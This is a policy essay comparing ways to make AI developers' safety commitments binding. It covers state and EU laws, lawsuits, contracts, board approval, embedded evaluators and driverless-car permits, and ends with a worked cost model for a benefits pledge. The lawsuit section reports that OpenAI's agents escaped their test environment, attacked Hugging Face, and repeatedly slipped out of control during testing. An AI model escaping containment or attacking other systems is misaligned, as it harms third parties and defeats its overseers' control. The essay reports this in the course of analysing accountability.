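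There is a reasonable case for having two documents, because a company that could be fined for missing any goal it published would probably publish fewer ambitious goals. But with two documents, the law enforces only the less ambitious promises.

People disagree about whether legislators should close the loophole by writing minimum standards. Gallagher relays Dean Ball's argument that the law's flexibility is a strength because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know the best rules. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, likewise regards mandatory transparency as the right starting point.

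Gallagher's alternative is modelled on accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards for American companies under a federal regulator's supervision. Auditors alone would not solve the problem, since an auditor checking Anthropic against an undemanding document would probably find it compliant.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed, a month after its own models had attacked another company (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

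### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and amended it in March 2026 to align it closely with California's law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It is due to take effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and a repeat violation can cost up to $3 million. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reports.

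*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, although the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. Such a federal law would override California's, so Congress could end developers' legal duty to follow their frameworks even if the frameworks themselves stayed the same.

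The European Union's AI Act gives legal weight to a system's "intended purpose", the use its provider specifies in material such as instructions, sales materials and technical documents. If a government agency takes a chatbot sold for drafting letters and turns it into a system for deciding who gets welfare, the agency can take on the legal duties of a provider of a high-risk system. Developers therefore have a reason to state purpose limits clearly, since this can shift responsibility to customers who ignore them. But the Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

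The EU also has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. As quoted by METR, it requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk based on what their models can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. When a model reaches the highest level, the developer must therefore define another. This addresses a weakness of frameworks with only one or two thresholds, which rapid progress can soon make obsolete.

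Signing the code is voluntary, but it helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, which is 600 times California's $1 million maximum for one violation.

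### Suing over a broken promise

Laws against deceiving the public apply to a much wider range of promises than laws about safety frameworks do. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI after the company's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models in secure, closely monitored environments, but did not follow its own internal policies.

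According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped the test environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to give details of every incident. No court has yet tested these claims. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and that it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

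California's AI safety law would have been hard to use in a case about the attack itself, because three of the four kinds of incident that companies must report under it involve actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe. Deception law doesn't require such harm, though the state must still show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people.

California is seeking $2,500 per violation from OpenAI, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices at issue and to install better monitoring and secure test environments. A court order requiring those safeguards could constrain OpenAI more than the fine, because OpenAI could not revise the order as it can its own policies.

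Other states have made similar arguments. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announced a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI hid ChatGPT's risks. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of attorneys general warned OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection law, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

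However, deception law does little to stop a company from openly withdrawing a promise. If Google had secretly built weapons in 2024, while still promising on its website not to, a state could have argued that it was misleading customers. After Google publicly deleted the promise, a state could no longer make that argument about later work.

### Contracts and technical controls bind the customer

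Neither side can change a contract alone, and if one side breaks it, the other can cancel or sue for damages. Members of the public who relied on a limit in the contract usually can't enforce it. A contract can also refer to rules that one party controls, as OpenAI's Pentagon contract does by citing department policy.

A licence for open model weights is harder to enforce. Meta's experience with Llama showed that such a licence mainly restrains users who have lawyers and something to lose.

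Developers that keep a model on their own servers can enforce their limits directly by closing accounts and using classifiers to block requests. A blocked request does no harm, whereas a contract usually provides a remedy only after someone discovers a breach. Developers lose these controls when they release a model's weights, because users can then run the model offline, leave out the classifier and train the model not to refuse.

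Technical controls such as hosting the model are good at making customers keep a developer's limits, but they do little to stop the developer from changing them. Anthropic can loosen its classifiers in an afternoon, and outsiders may notice only that the model now answers more questions.

### Approval by a board, a trust or a state

A company can make its promises harder to break by requiring someone else's consent. METR compared twelve safety frameworks and found that all of them let the company revise its rules and included some form of accountability, but only eight set conditions for halting development of a model.

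Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report if the company decides to proceed partly because its model adds little to existing risk. Williams and Freund explain that an independent third party must review a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic judges that it has redacted the report significantly. An outsider also checks every year whether the company has followed its main procedures. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have gone further, with little added burden, by requiring board approval for any model above a certain capability level.

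Board approval gives a second group the chance to say no, but directors also care about the company's revenue. OpenAI has made one commitment to an outsider with different interests, California's attorney general. When the state cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement with him that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico.

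OpenAI presumably can't abolish that committee without the state's consent. But the agreement specifies who reviews a model, not what they must decide, and it didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still testing some of the models involved.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six members of METR's staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

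OpenAI followed in November with four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), as described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These arrangements could make it much more likely that someone notices a broken promise. An outsider reading a safety report sees only the tests the company chose to describe, while an evaluator with internal access might find that a test failed or was never run. METR's review of Anthropic's August Risk Report had already shown how much private evidence can add.

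A delay in publication may matter more than a redaction. If an evaluator finds that a safeguard doesn't work, a report published before launch could persuade the company to wait. If the report comes out a month later, millions of people may already be using the model. OpenAI can request a delay but apparently can't insist on one, so the effect of these requests depends largely on how often evaluators agree to them.

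Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Their access is similar, but METR's staff have less power. Bank examiners work for a government agency that can order a bank to change its behaviour, and the bank can't ask them to leave. METR can only publish its findings, and neither company appears to be under any legal duty to keep its evaluators.

### Driverless cars need permission to go further

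California regulates driverless cars more strictly than AI models. A company that wants to operate driverless cars must tell the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) where and under what conditions they will drive, including the types of road, speeds and weather. It needs the DMV's approval before it widens those conditions, so better software doesn't by itself allow it to do more.

The state can also take permission away. In November 2026 the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways immediately, after a series of traffic violations went viral. One video, with 1.78 million views, showed a Waymo trying to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then voluntarily took its cars off highways in its other markets (Lansing, 2026, *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*).

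Losing a permit costs a company more as its business grows. A one-year ban on freeway trips would cost $10 million in revenue if those trips earn $10 million a year, and $1 billion if they earn $1 billion. A fixed fine of $1 million would soon become trivial by comparison.

This system would be difficult to copy for general-purpose AI. Misuse of a chatbot usually happens in private, so it is harder to notice than a car breaking traffic law on a public road. A language model also has thousands of uses, and requiring a regulator to approve each one would delay a lot of harmless work. Prior approval seems more practical for a short list of sensitive uses, such as identifying suspects or deciding who gets public benefits.

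The four questions give different answers for each device.

| Device | What it fixes | Who can change it | Who can see a breach | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer's current framework | The developer, if it publishes a reason | Mostly staff | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Measurable risk levels, one of them not yet reached | The EU, though developers choose whether to sign | Staff and EU officials | Up to 3% of turnover under the AI Act |
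| California's deception law | The truth of what a company tells the public | Legislators and courts | Staff, customers and investigators | $2,500 per violation, plus court orders |
| Contract | Terms between supplier and customer | Both parties together | Usually only the parties | Cancellation or damages |
| Licence for open weights | Terms for people who download the model | The developer, for later releases | Almost nobody | A lawsuit, if the developer finds out |
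| Hosting and classifiers | Which requests get an answer | The developer | The developer | A blocked request or closed account |
| Board or trust approval | Who must consent | Usually the company | Insiders | Mainly reputation |
| Embedded evaluators | Access to internal evidence | The developer and the evaluator | The evaluator | Mainly reputation, after publication |
| Driverless permit | Where and how the cars operate | The state | Police, passengers and bystanders | Loss of permission to operate |

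### Rewriting a vague pledge

Suppose a developer promises, "We will not let our AI unfairly deny people the benefits they need." Almost nobody could prove that it broke this promise, because it could call any refusal fair or argue that its AI only made a recommendation. A stronger version might have five parts.

- **Defined terms.** No customer may use the company's models to refuse, cut or suspend a public benefit unless a trained official has read the claimant's file and made the decision. A public benefit is any money, food, housing or medical care that a government provides to people who qualify.
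- **Audit log.** For every refusal, the customer records the model's recommendation, the official's name and the time the official spent on the file. An outside auditor checks a random sample each quarter and publishes the results.
- **End condition.** The limit ends for a given benefit once the auditor has found, two years in a row, that the model wrongly refuses fewer eligible people than trained officials do, both overall and among disabled claimants.
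- **Notice period.** The company publishes any other change 180 days before it takes effect.
- **Named approver.** Any other change also needs the written consent of a legal-aid charity, which the pledge names. The company signs a contract that lets the charity enforce this in court.

The log records time because an official who signs 400 refusals in an hour can't be reading the files. The sample can be small. If 1% of refusals break the rule, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The company should include the end condition only if it objects because models make mistakes, and leave it out if it believes that people have a right to a human decision.

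The rule B ≤ R + pF gives a rough idea of how well each version would survive. Under this rule, a limit holds as long as the gain from dropping it (B) is no more than the lost reputation (R) plus the expected penalty (pF, the chance of a penalty times its size). California's AI safety law doesn't cover benefit decisions, so the example uses the penalty for deception, $2,500 per violation. If the developer kept its pledge on its website while secretly letting agencies in California issue 20,000 automated refusals a year, and a court counted each refusal as a violation, F would be $50 million.

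Suppose also that breaking the limit would earn the developer $20 million a year (B) and cost it $15 million in reputation (R). The chance of a penalty (p) is 1% under the vague pledge, because its meaning is uncertain, and 40% under the new one, because of the log. Three events then change the figures.

- A more capable model triples the number of cases that agencies can automate, which triples both B and F.
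- A new rival offers automated refusals, putting another $10 million of the developer's sales at risk. R falls to $5 million because the practice has become normal.
- A large customer threatens to cancel $80 million of other business unless the developer gives in.

| Situation | B | R + pF, vague pledge | R + pF, new pledge | Does the new pledge hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $20m | $15.5m | $35m | Yes |
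| Capability jump | $60m | $16.5m | $75m | Yes |
| New rival | $30m | $5.5m | $25m | No |
| Demanding customer | $100m | $15.5m | $35m | No |

The vague pledge fails even at the start. The new pledge survives the capability jump because the penalty grows with the number of refusals. If the model also becomes accurate enough to meet the end condition, the limit ends as promised, without a breach. But the result depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If the court treated the false pledge as a single violation, F would be $2,500 and the new pledge would also fail at the start.

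The penalty is too small to hold the developer to its pledge under pressure from the rival or the demanding customer. pF would match the customer's threat only if the court counted 85,000 violations rather than 20,000. The developer could also avoid the penalty altogether by openly withdrawing the pledge, since deception law punishes a false promise but not a cancelled one.

The notice period and the approver are there to prevent that. A rival's arrival isn't an end condition, so the developer would have to persuade the charity that the limit no longer protects anyone, and then wait 180 days. If the large customer demanded an answer within three days, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, the developer could truthfully reply that it had no power to agree. The customer might still take its $80 million elsewhere, and the charity would also have to withstand some pressure.
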